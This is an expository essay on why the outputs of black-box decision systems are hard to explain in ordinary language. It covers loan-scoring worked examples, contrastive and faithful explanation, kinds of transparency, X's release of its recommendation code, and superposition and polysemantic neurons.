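# Black-box decision systems and the limits of explaining their outputs in ordinary language

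## What a learned decision is and what counts as explaining it

A black-box decision system is one whose outputs people can see but whose route from input to output they cannot follow, because it is secret or too complex. Institutions use such systems to assess loan applications, recommend medical treatment and predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For example, a bank employee enters an applicant's details into a program, the program returns a number, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

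Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider telling a refused applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no' to your request". The reply is true and may even count as a reason for the refusal, but the applicant learns nothing from it about how the result arose. They compare it to telling a child "because I said so". The applicant wants something closer to a narrative explanation, an account in ordinary language that names a few causes or reasons and connects them to the result. Whether anyone can supply one depends partly on how the program came to compute what it does.

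### How training sets a model's parameters

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A programmer might write a rule that the bank refuses any applicant with two missed payments in the past year. If an applicant asks why the limit is two and not three, the person who chose that number can give a reason, though it may be a weak one.

Machine learning replaces most of these choices with a procedure. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes a typical loan risk assessor. Its developers collect training examples, which are records of previous applicants' income, age and home address, and of whether they repaid on time. The developers also pick a type of model, which is in effect a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training program then runs through the examples. For each one, it computes the model's output, measures the error against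 what the borrower did, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A two-parameter model is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a steady job, x₂ is 1 for an applicant with savings, and both weights start at 0.3. In the first record, a borrower with a job and savings repaid, so the score should have been 1. The model gives 0.6, and the squared error is 0.16. The slope of that error with respect to each weight is −0.8, so raising either weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.08 to 0.38, and the same borrower would now score 0.76. In the second record, a borrower with a job and no savings defaulted. The score should have been 0 and the model gives 0.38, so the weight on the job falls to 0.304. The weight on savings stays at 0.38 because that input was 0.

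The training program computed the weight of 0.304 from the records of two past borrowers, a starting value and a step size, and nobody chose it. If the program had taken the two records in the opposite order, the weight would have been 0.332. In a working system the same loop runs over many thousands of records, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes models whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values. Zednik points out that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final parameter values, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. He regards this as a strength as well as a drawback, since training often finds subtle solutions that a programmer would have missed.

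### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning system reaches its results. The first is secrecy, which a company may use to protect a trade secret or an agency may use to stop people from gaming the system. The second is that reading code takes specialist skill, which most people affected by a decision lack. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises a function over a great many dimensions at once, and human reasoning, which proceeds in small steps and uses concepts that are meaningful to people.

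Disclosure can remove secrecy, and training or expert help can make up for a lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. A statistician with full access to the model, including every parameter, may be able to read the code and still be unable to say why one applicant failed. This kind of opacity makes explanation a scientific problem as well as a policy one, and methods for explaining learned models mostly try to get around it.

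Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know the elements that would explain its behaviour. What each person needs to know depends on their role. The bank teller who types in the data needs to know the format for a date of birth, and the back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An auditor needs to know whether the model associates a foreign place of birth with risk, and an engineer who must repair it needs to know the variables inside. The applicant needs to know which factors counted against the application, and may be entitled to that information under data-protection law. A printout of the parameters might help the engineer, but not the others. Explainability is therefore also relative to a person. A result is explainable to someone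 if they can learn why it came out as it did, in terms they can understand and use.

### What people expect of an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. His survey drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Three of its findings apply to the refused loan: everyday explanations are contrastive, they select a few causes out of many, and they are social.

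An explanation is contrastive when it answers the question "why this rather than that?". Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

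A contrastive question is easier to answer in one respect. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention that the animal has six legs, though six legs alone do not make a beetle. But the explainer has to guess the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, distinguish contrasts between properties, between objects and between times. A refused applicant might want to know why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, why it approved a neighbour's but not theirs, or why it refused them now when it approved them last year. The answers can differ, and the word "why" alone doesn't tell a program which one to give. Explaining why the bank refused the applicant rather than not refusing them does not help much, since Lipton showed that this amounts to listing every cause.

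Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, concern a plain fact and imply no contrast. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and thinks that older theories could handle the matter if they were. The dispute hardly matters for refused loans, because the applicant expected or hoped for something else, and both sides agree that contrasts arise when an event is unexpected.

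People explain an event by selecting a few of its causes, because its complete causal history is far too long. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story a few paragraphs long in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. When the psychologist Denis Hilton charted it, he found more than 20 events and 30 relevant causes, but people named very few of them. In one version of the story, Mr Jones drove home by an unusual route, and in the other he took his normal route but left early. Participants had to finish a sentence beginning "if only", and they mostly undid whichever detail was unusual. The same preference explains why people find faulty seals a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every shuttle launch.

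Explanations are social because one person gives them to another, and a good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed this person already knew about George's character, and others believed the person knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants adjusted their explanations to supply what they thought was missing. Besold and Uckelman make a similar point with the question of why a car is red. "Because it reflects light of a certain wavelength" suits a physics lesson, while "because someone painted it" suits a police officer who has been looking for a blue car with that number plate. In their view, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the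 question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. They also require it to be at least approximately true.

People prefer simple explanations more than the odds justify, which should caution anyone who designs explanations to suit human taste. Tania Lombrozo described a patient to participants whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Many chose the single disease even after she gave them base rates that made the combination more likely, although the base rates weakened the preference.

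### Causes, justifying reasons and the scope of an answer

Someone who asks "why" may also want either a cause of the decision or a justification for it. If missed payments lowered the applicant's score, they are a cause of the refusal. A justification supports the claim that the refusal was right, for example by arguing that borrowers who miss payments default more often and that a bank may decline such a risk. Miller distinguishes the two, noting that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it came about. The two can be entirely different, as when a model's output depends on an applicant's postcode but the bank defends the refusal, quite reasonably, by pointing to the applicant's debts.

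Ordinary speech about human action tends to hide this. Miller reports the psychologist Bertram Malle's observation that we ask for a woman's reasons for choosing a book but for the causes of a man's fall. Malle uses "reasons" to mean the beliefs and desires in light of which a person acted. A scoring formula has no such reasons, though the bank that uses it does. De Graaf and Malle argue that people nonetheless assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will expect the same kind of explanations from them as from each other. An applicant who hears "because of your missed payments" may therefore mistake a statement about arithmetic for a considered judgement. Biran and McKeown, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, suggest that explaining how a system reached a prediction will also show listeners whether to believe it if they have enough expertise, but most loan applicants do not.

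An explanation can also be local, covering one decision or a few very similar ones, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all possible inputs. "This application failed because of your missed payments" is local, and "missed payments count for more than income" is global. An applicant usually needs a local explanation, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs a global one. Readers can be misled when they mistake one kind for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare many of the simplified models that researchers offer as explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert knows roughly where such an approximation stops working. A member of the public who doesn't know this may apply a local approximation to cases it does not fit, such as next year's application with a higher income.

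### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can meet all these expectations and still misdescribe the system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this problem. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the system reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader.

Their main example is a second model that writes post-hoc explanations, meaning explanations produced by a procedure outside the decision itself. At the bank, developers might collect explanations that human loan officers wrote in the past and train a text generator to imitate them. Suppose the scoring model then refuses an applicant largely because of the applicant's address. The generator produces "income too low for the amount requested", because officers usually wrote that about similar applicants.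 The sentence is fluent and contrastive, and it names a single cause that any applicant would recognise, but it is false as an account of the refusal. The generator's training did not reward agreement with the scoring model's computation, so even a correct sentence would have been correct by luck.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case where legal consequences follow. For example, a judge may read a prediction of reoffending and believe that the attached explanation shows how the model arrived at it. With an unconvincing explanation, the judge would at least have reason to doubt it.

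Asking readers whether an explanation seems right does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Their ratings measure plausibility, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance on a task does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, by trusting the outputs that come with sensible-looking words, but every highlight would misrepresent what mattered to the model. An explanation can also be faithful when the model is wrong. Camburu's definition, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, separates an accurate description of the model's decision process from a sound argument for the correct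 answer, so a faithful explanation of a bad decision should show the bad grounds for it.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, relying on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in existing methods. Some assume that two models that make the same decisions reason alike, and count it against an explanation method if it explains them differently. Others expect similar explanations when similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Still others erase the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes, which presupposes that each part contributes independently of the others. All of these assumptions are open to question, and Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly decline to endorse the assumption of independence.

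Such tests can refute a method with a single counterexample, but no practical number of successes can prove it. An explanation is also shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. This fits Besold and Uckelman's requirement of approximate truth, but it leaves open how much error a refused applicant should accept.

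### The loan formula

A very small scoring rule makes it possible to compare methods of explanation on one case. The rule is invented, and no bank uses it. It has three inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- A is 1 if the applicant has sufficient income.
- B is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments.
- C is 1 if the applicant has lived for more than two years at one address.

The score is

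score = 0.2A + 0.2B + 0.4AB + 0.1C

where AB means A multiplied by B. The bank approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or more.

The applicant has insufficient income and a record of missed payments, but has lived at the same address for more than two years. So A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. The score is 0.1, and the bank refuses the loan. A comparison applicant with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 and gets the loan.

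## Why readable code does not explain a result

Anyone can read the loan formula's four terms, enter an applicant's details and get the same score as the bank. A program has logical transparency when people can inspect and repeat every step in this way. People who demand that organisations publish their algorithms are usually asking for logical transparency, but it doesn't guarantee explainability. The two differ even in a formula this short, and the difference grows with the size of the model.

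### What "the code is open" can mean

If the bank had learned the weights in the loan formula from old loans, it could publish three different things and call any of them its code.

- The training program is the procedure that set the weights, but the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 appear nowhere in it. A reader can learn which inputs the developers allowed and what error they told the program to reduce.
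- The trained parameters are those missing numbers. With them, and the code that applies them, a reader can calculate the score of any applicant.
- The record of one run contains the inputs A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, the score of 0.1 and the software version. It lets the applicant check the facts. If the bank had confused the applicant with a namesake who missed payments, only this record would reveal it.

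In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system, any of which someone can have without the others. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm and how its parts work together. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual data and hardware.

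Creel's examples come mostly from science. Cosmologists knew which model they wanted to compute, but comparing its results from two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, exposed coding errors that their field had missed. They had functional transparency without full structural transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the source code will not reveal that this happened during a given flight. Creel also applies run transparency to defendants' risk scores that count prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the bias enters through the data, so an inspector who looks only at the code will miss it.

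People usually lack functional transparency with neural networks. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Developers understand the learning algorithm well. Given the weights, they can also trace an image through every neuron of a smaller network, but this does not tell them how much each neuron contributed or why the network classified the image correctly. Zednik observes that developers typically have all the parameter values, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. One reason is that many networks learn abstract representations that do not map neatly onto individual parameters.

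### How much did income matter?

The loan formula is transparent in all of these ways, so a simple question about it, such as how much income mattered, ought to have a simple answer.

Start from the approved comparison applicant, who has A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 and scores 0.9. Change A to 0 and the score falls to 0.3, so income was worth 0.6. Now start from the refused applicant, who has A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1 and scores 0.1. Change A to 1 and the score rises to 0.3, so income would have been worth 0.2. Both calculations are correct. Subtracting the score without income from the score with it shows where the difference comes from:

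(0.2 + 0.2B + 0.4B + 0.1C) − (0.2B + 0.1C) = 0.2 + 0.4B

Income adds 0.2 for someone with missed payments and 0.6 for someone without them. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Without the term 0.4AB, income would add 0.2 for everyone, and the question of how much it matters would have a single answer. The reader can see the whole formula, so the lack of a single answer is not due to secrecy.

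An auditor might prefer to average income's weight across applicants. If 80% of them have no missed payments, the average is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. But that figure depends on who applies, so it could change next year even if the formula stayed the same.

Dividing the approved applicant's score of 0.9 among the inputs does not produce a single explanation either. Removing income lowers the score by 0.6, removing the clean payment record also lowers it by 0.6, and removing the stable address lowers it by 0.1. These losses total 1.3, which is 0.4 more than the score itself. Removing either income or the clean record also removes the 0.4 interaction term, so the total counts that term twice. Someone has to choose how to divide it between the two inputs, and Shapley values, from game theory, are one convention for doing so.

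Measuring income's effect on the bank's yes-or-no decision gives yet another answer. Without sufficient income, the approved applicant would have fallen below the 0.5 threshold, so income was decisive, but the refused applicant would have stayed below it even with sufficient income. The question "How much did income matter?" is therefore incomplete until the person asking it specifies what to compare with what, much as Miller found for everyday "why" questions.

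### Too many steps to follow

Humphreys suggested that a complex computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that the difficulty is the computation's length, not its speed. Even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can go through it afterwards. Checking every step of a large program could take longer than a human life.

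The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. The loan formula meets this test because its five multiplications, three additions and comparison with 0.5 take about a minute with a pencil.

A person could not check a language model's output by working through its arithmetic, even for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Such a model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 14 billion operations. A person who checked one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about 440 years for one token and about 44,000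 years for an answer of 100 tokens.

A team of 440 people could check the arithmetic for the token in a year, and each could certify that some 32 million multiplications and additions were correct. Still, none of them would know why the model chose that word. Creel argues that even if people could check a large program by hand, they might still not understand how the steps interact or how much each one contributed to the result. The same problem arose with the loan formula, where the arithmetic took a minute but income still had no single contribution.

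Creel also objects that Lipton's definition may demand too little. A person might easily follow one path through an otherwise incomprehensible program, such as the path on which it immediately returns an error message. This would explain that output but almost nothing about the rest of the program. Simulatability is useful for testing whether a person can check a result, but it is a poor measure of whether they understand the model.

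### What theory adds

Two ideas from the theory of computation do not show that understanding such a model is impossible in principle, though they can seem to.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as "approves at least one applicant with missed payments". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property.

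The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. For any program P, one can write a loan program that first runs P and then, if P stops, approves everyone, including applicants with missed payments. If P runs forever, the loan program approves nobody. A procedure that could always determine whether a loan program approves applicants with missed payments could therefore determine whether any program stops, contradicting Turing's result.

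The theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop. A particular trained network, however, carries out a fixed number of operations for each input and then stops. Its inputs have limited size and precision, so there are finitely many of them, and someone could in principle settle a question about its behaviour by trying them all. Trying all eight possible inputs to the loan formula shows that the highest score for anyone with missed payments is 0.3, so the bank never approves such a person. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to try. This is a practical limit that people can sometimes get around. For small networks, software can prove certain properties without trying every input.

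The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that the outcome of some processes can be found only by going through the steps or doing an equivalent amount of work. He calls this computational irreducibility. In his best-known example, Rule 30, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line but produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram argues that such processes are common, but this is a broad conjecture that he has not proved for the systems it is supposed to cover.

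A given network is not necessarily irreducible. Engineers often train a small network to reproduce most of a larger one's outputs, which suggests that at least some large networks have approximate shortcuts. Irreducibility is also mainly about prediction. The operators of a language model can get the next token in a fraction of a second by running the model, so they hardly need a shortcut to the output. They want a short account of why the model produced it. Even a process with no shortcut to its exact result may have regularities that people can describe.

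### Publishing code and holding institutions to account

Theory doesn't rule out explanation, but a regulator still has to decide what to demand from the bank. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued against making source code the main demand because, in their view, disclosing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Access to source code is not enough to explain a result, for several reasons. Many people lack the skill to read code, as Burrell described, and even experts often struggle to work out what a program will do. The Heartbleed security flaw, for example, went unnoticed for two years in widely used software whose code anyone could read. With machine learning, the source code shows the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. A person who has read the published rule may still wonder whether the institution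 used it in their case. This worry is greatest when a process includes chance, as when an airport picks passengers for extra screening, because a passenger cannot tell a random selection from an official's whim.

The argument that disclosure is unnecessary relies on cryptography. Before it decides any applications, the bank could publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the formula but prevents the bank from swapping it later. For each refusal, the bank could then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed formula gives this result for this applicant's data, without revealing what the formula is. Kroll and colleagues call the resulting guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that an institution applies the same announced rules in every case. They acknowledge that consistent rules can still be bad. An applicant who received such a proof would also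 know only that the bank had not singled them out, not which factors counted against them. Publishing the formula might not give them a usable answer either, and the EU's highest court has since held that an algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that this undervalues audits, which compare a system's inputs and outputs to see whether it systematically disadvantages a group. Social scientists have long audited human decision makers, for example by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in only one trait. Kim counts audits as a form of transparency, although they need not reveal the code. She also argues that technical safeguards cannot replace audits, because bias often originates outside the program. A hiring system that learns from prejudiced supervisors' ratings can discriminate even if its code works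 exactly as intended.

Kroll and colleagues doubted how much audits could show, since no one can test every input to a realistic system. They also suggested that the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* might prevent an organisation from correcting a bias it had found. Kim reads the case more narrowly, as one about an employer that took action against identifiable people because of their race. On her reading, organisations are still free to revise an algorithm for future decisions. Both sides are right on the technical point, since audits cannot rule out a rare failure but can uncover a pattern that affects thousands of people.

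Disclosure is useful even when nobody can understand a model by reading it, because it makes such tests easier. Running all eight combinations through the loan formula shows that the bank approves exactly those applicants who have both sufficient income and no missed payments. The address never changes a decision, although someone who reads the formula may worry that the term 0.1C harms people who have recently moved. With a larger model, investigators who have the parameters can run as many trials as their resources allow, without asking the company for access or depending on the cases it chooses to show them.

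Successful tests can justify trust without supplying an explanation. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of machine-learning methods they do not understand, provided that other methods independently check the results. But a refused loan applicant needs a reason for the decision, and the model's owner owes them one even if the model is right about most borrowers.

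### What X published

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has more than once released parts of the recommendation system that selects and ranks the posts in each user's feed. These releases show that how much a reader can learn from "the code" depends on what it includes.

When Twitter first published its algorithm in 2023, it said it was withholding the training data, the model weights, the code for recommending ads, and any code that it thought could compromise users' safety or privacy. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that key parameters and sets of input features were also missing or abstracted. A former Twitter executive told Fortune that publishing the algorithm without the data was "completely dishonest" (*Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion*, 2023).

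That was too harsh, because outsiders did learn something. For each post, the system predicted how likely the user was to react in various ways, and a formula multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. Twitter published this handful of weights but withheld the model weights, which are separate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that, under the published weights, negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet" counted heavily, so users could improve their feeds by giving it. The article also warned that platforms adjust such weights often, and Twitter had already changed the file once since the release.

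In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all the code that recommends posts and ads and to update it every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. X released code on 20 January. In its notes on the ranking model, X (2026) called the contents "example code" and the central network a "sample" implementation. According to Bessi's review of the releases in the newsletter *Machine Learning At Scale*, the January version lacked the component that mixes ads into the feed and the one that classifies the content of posts.

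The release of 15 May 2026 included both. The README (X, 2026) also describes a program that runs the selection and ranking stages together, and a small trained model that lets outsiders try the program on their own computers. It does not mention any release of the full-size model's parameters or of the training data. It gives the scoring formula as a weighted sum over predicted actions, with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative weights for actions such as blocking, but it does not give the values of the weights.

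The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like post 1 and a 2% chance that they will reply to it. For post 2, it predicts a 5% chance of each. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, post 1 ranks first, with a score of 0.12 to 0.10. If a reply has a weight of 10 instead, post 2 ranks first, with a score of 0.55 to 0.30. Someone who has the formula but not the weights cannot tell which post the user will see first.

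The code does answer some questions completely. For example, a friend's post may never appear because it contains a keyword the user has muted, since a filter removes such posts before scoring. The code also shows that the ranking model compares each post with the user's history and never with the other candidates, so those candidates cannot lower the score the model gives it. A later step, however, does lower the scores of repeated posts by one author.

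Programmers wrote those rules, and each one can be stated in a sentence. But X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its rules of thumb, and that a learned network now determines relevance from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. If a post passed the filters and ranked high, it did so mainly because of the probabilities this network computed. An outsider can rerun the calculation with the small model, change the user's history and see how the ranking changes, but the result may not hold for the full-size model that ranks the real feed.

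## Why learned functions resist a short verbal account

A programmer at X could describe the muted-keyword filter in a sentence because the filter implements a rule that someone had already stated. X's ranking network learned its function in training, without anyone stating a rule first. A sentence might still describe that function, since training sometimes arrives at a simple rule. Often, though, a learned function has properties that prevent a short description in different ways.

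### Many small causes

Suppose a bank scores applicants on 200 yes-or-no items. Each favorable answer adds between 0.003 and 0.007 to the score, for a maximum of 1, and the bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5. An applicant scores 0.49 and asks why they were rejected.

The items in this formula don't interact, and anyone can look up what each was worth. But the applicant missed about 100 items, worth 0.51 in total, and the three largest could account for at most 0.021 of that, or 4%. A loan officer who cites those three is telling the truth, but citing three others would be nearly as accurate. Any of thousands of pairs of items would have lifted the score to 0.5. Miller found that people explain events by picking out one or two unusual causes, and none of the missed items is unusual enough to pick.

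Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model like this intelligible but not fathomable, meaning that a person can inspect any part of it but cannot take it in all at once.

### Interactions without a pattern

The loan formula's single interaction can be described in one sentence: income counts for more if the applicant has no missed payments. Each further interaction adds another "if" to the description. A formula of this kind with n yes-or-no inputs can have a separate weight for every combination of inputs, so it can have up to 2ⁿ terms. With three inputs there are eight possible terms, of which the loan formula uses four.

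Zerilli cites a network that uses 80 facts about an offender to predict whether that person will reoffend. Eighty inputs form 3,160 pairs, 82,160 groups of three and about 10²⁴ combinations in all. The network has only three hidden layers, of 10, 40 and 4 neurons, so if every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, about 1,360 weights link the inputs to the last hidden layer. A list of these weights is far shorter than a list of the interactions would be, but the weights are numbers, and nobody has a shorter description in words. The psychologist David Marr wrote in 1977 of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and Zerilli argues that neural networks are such systems.

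A function is hard to describe briefly when its inputs interact in many ways and no pattern covers the interactions. When there is a pattern, the description can be short even if every input interacts with every other. For example, a rule might approve an applicant if an odd number of the 80 inputs equal 1. The effect of each input depends on all the others, but the rule takes only one sentence to state.

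### Patterns that people have no words for

A model may also rely on something real in the data that people do not notice. The classic evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier mislabels after changes too small for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that the classifier was responding to genuine information in making these errors, which many researchers had treated as a defect.

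"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment with a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships. The researchers altered each photograph imperceptibly so that an existing classifier would assign it to another class chosen at random, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs looked wrongly labelled, with dogs marked as ships and ships marked as cats. A new network trained only on this collection correctly classified about 63% of ordinary photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

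The network could not have learned this from the visible content of the training pictures, because the labels contradicted that content. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, and the same faint patterns must occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their class. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because they are useful for prediction but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran showed that one can also construct adversarial examples that contain no useful features of this kind. The account therefore does not cover every case, but it does establish that a network can predict well from patterns people cannot see.

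If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" mainly because of a pattern of pixels that most people wouldn't recognize, then "because of the pointed ears" is a plausible but false explanation. An accurate explanation would have to cite the pattern, which has no name. An engineer could display it as an image, but most people would see only static.

### Rules that are hard to follow and rules that make no sense

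In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) distinguished two complaints that people often confuse. A rule is inscrutable if it is too complex for people to follow how it reaches a result. A rule is non-intuitive if people can follow it but cannot see why its factors should matter.

The bank's 200-item score is inscrutable in practice, even if each item, such as a steady job, makes obvious sense. A non-intuitive rule might subtract 0.3 from the score of anyone who applies between two and four in the morning, because such borrowers defaulted more often in the past. An applicant could understand this rule completely and predict its effect, but would still ask what the hour has to do with repaying a loan.

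A simpler model or a good summary can make a rule easier to follow, but it cannot explain how the hour relates to the debt. Someone has to investigate that outside the model. People in financial trouble may sleep badly, which would make the hour a rough sign of distress. Or the old records may contain many night-shift workers from a factory that closed, in which case the bank is penalising people for a past event that has nothing to do with them. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted institutions to document how and why they built a model, as well as describe its rules. Non-robust features can be both inscrutable and non-intuitive, which makes them especially hard to put into words.

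### Concepts spread over many neurons

Because it is hard to describe how inputs affect an output, an engineer might instead look inside the network for intermediate steps that match familiar ideas. Each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. If one neuron had a high value only for dogs and another only for wheels, the engineer could describe a decision by listing the active neurons.

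Researchers who examined individual neurons in image models found that many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several things with no obvious connection. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, offered superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons instead of a single one.

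Two neurons can represent five concepts. Their values serve as coordinates on a plane, where the concepts dog, apple, heart, clock and boat can lie 72 degrees apart on a circle. Dog is then at (1, 0) and apple at (0.31, 0.95). To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the concept's matching coordinate and adds the two results.

| Concept | Strength when only a dog is present | Strength when a dog and a heart are present |
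|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Clock | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Boat | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If only a dog is present, a later layer can get the right answer by ignoring every reading below 0.5. If a dog and a heart are both present, the strongest reading is for an apple, which is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same confusion with a similar diagram.

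The arrangement works well when concepts are rare. If each of the five appears independently in one input out of 1,000, two of them appear together in only about one input out of 100,000. The network can therefore represent five concepts with two neurons and make only occasional errors. But someone who looks only at the first neuron can't tell whether a value of 0.31 means an apple or a boat.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks built for the purpose, and worked out when it should occur. They suggested that it might also occur in real networks, where their best evidence was that the theory predicted the kind of polysemantic neurons researchers had already seen. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability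 research at Google DeepMind, on this point. Suppose two neurons hold two concepts, with cat at (0.7, 0.7) and car at (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, and an engineer can separate the two concepts by adding and subtracting the neurons' values.

Researchers have trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to recover the separate concepts in a model. However, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams obtained different maps of the same model.

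### Evidence that neurons are more orderly

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to spread this view, argued in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely mistaken. He had co-written influential work on neurons in image models in 2020 and later started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

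Cammarata returned to the cat-and-car neuron to look for a single thing that might activate it, and decided it was a V shape. Cat faces and the fronts of cars both have pointed contours. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its value the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

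Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated functions develop through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then comes to detect related things. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they had nothing in common. Another neuron responded to "pr" and to apparently random strings from web addresses, which turned out to contain words with "pr" when Cammarata decoded them.

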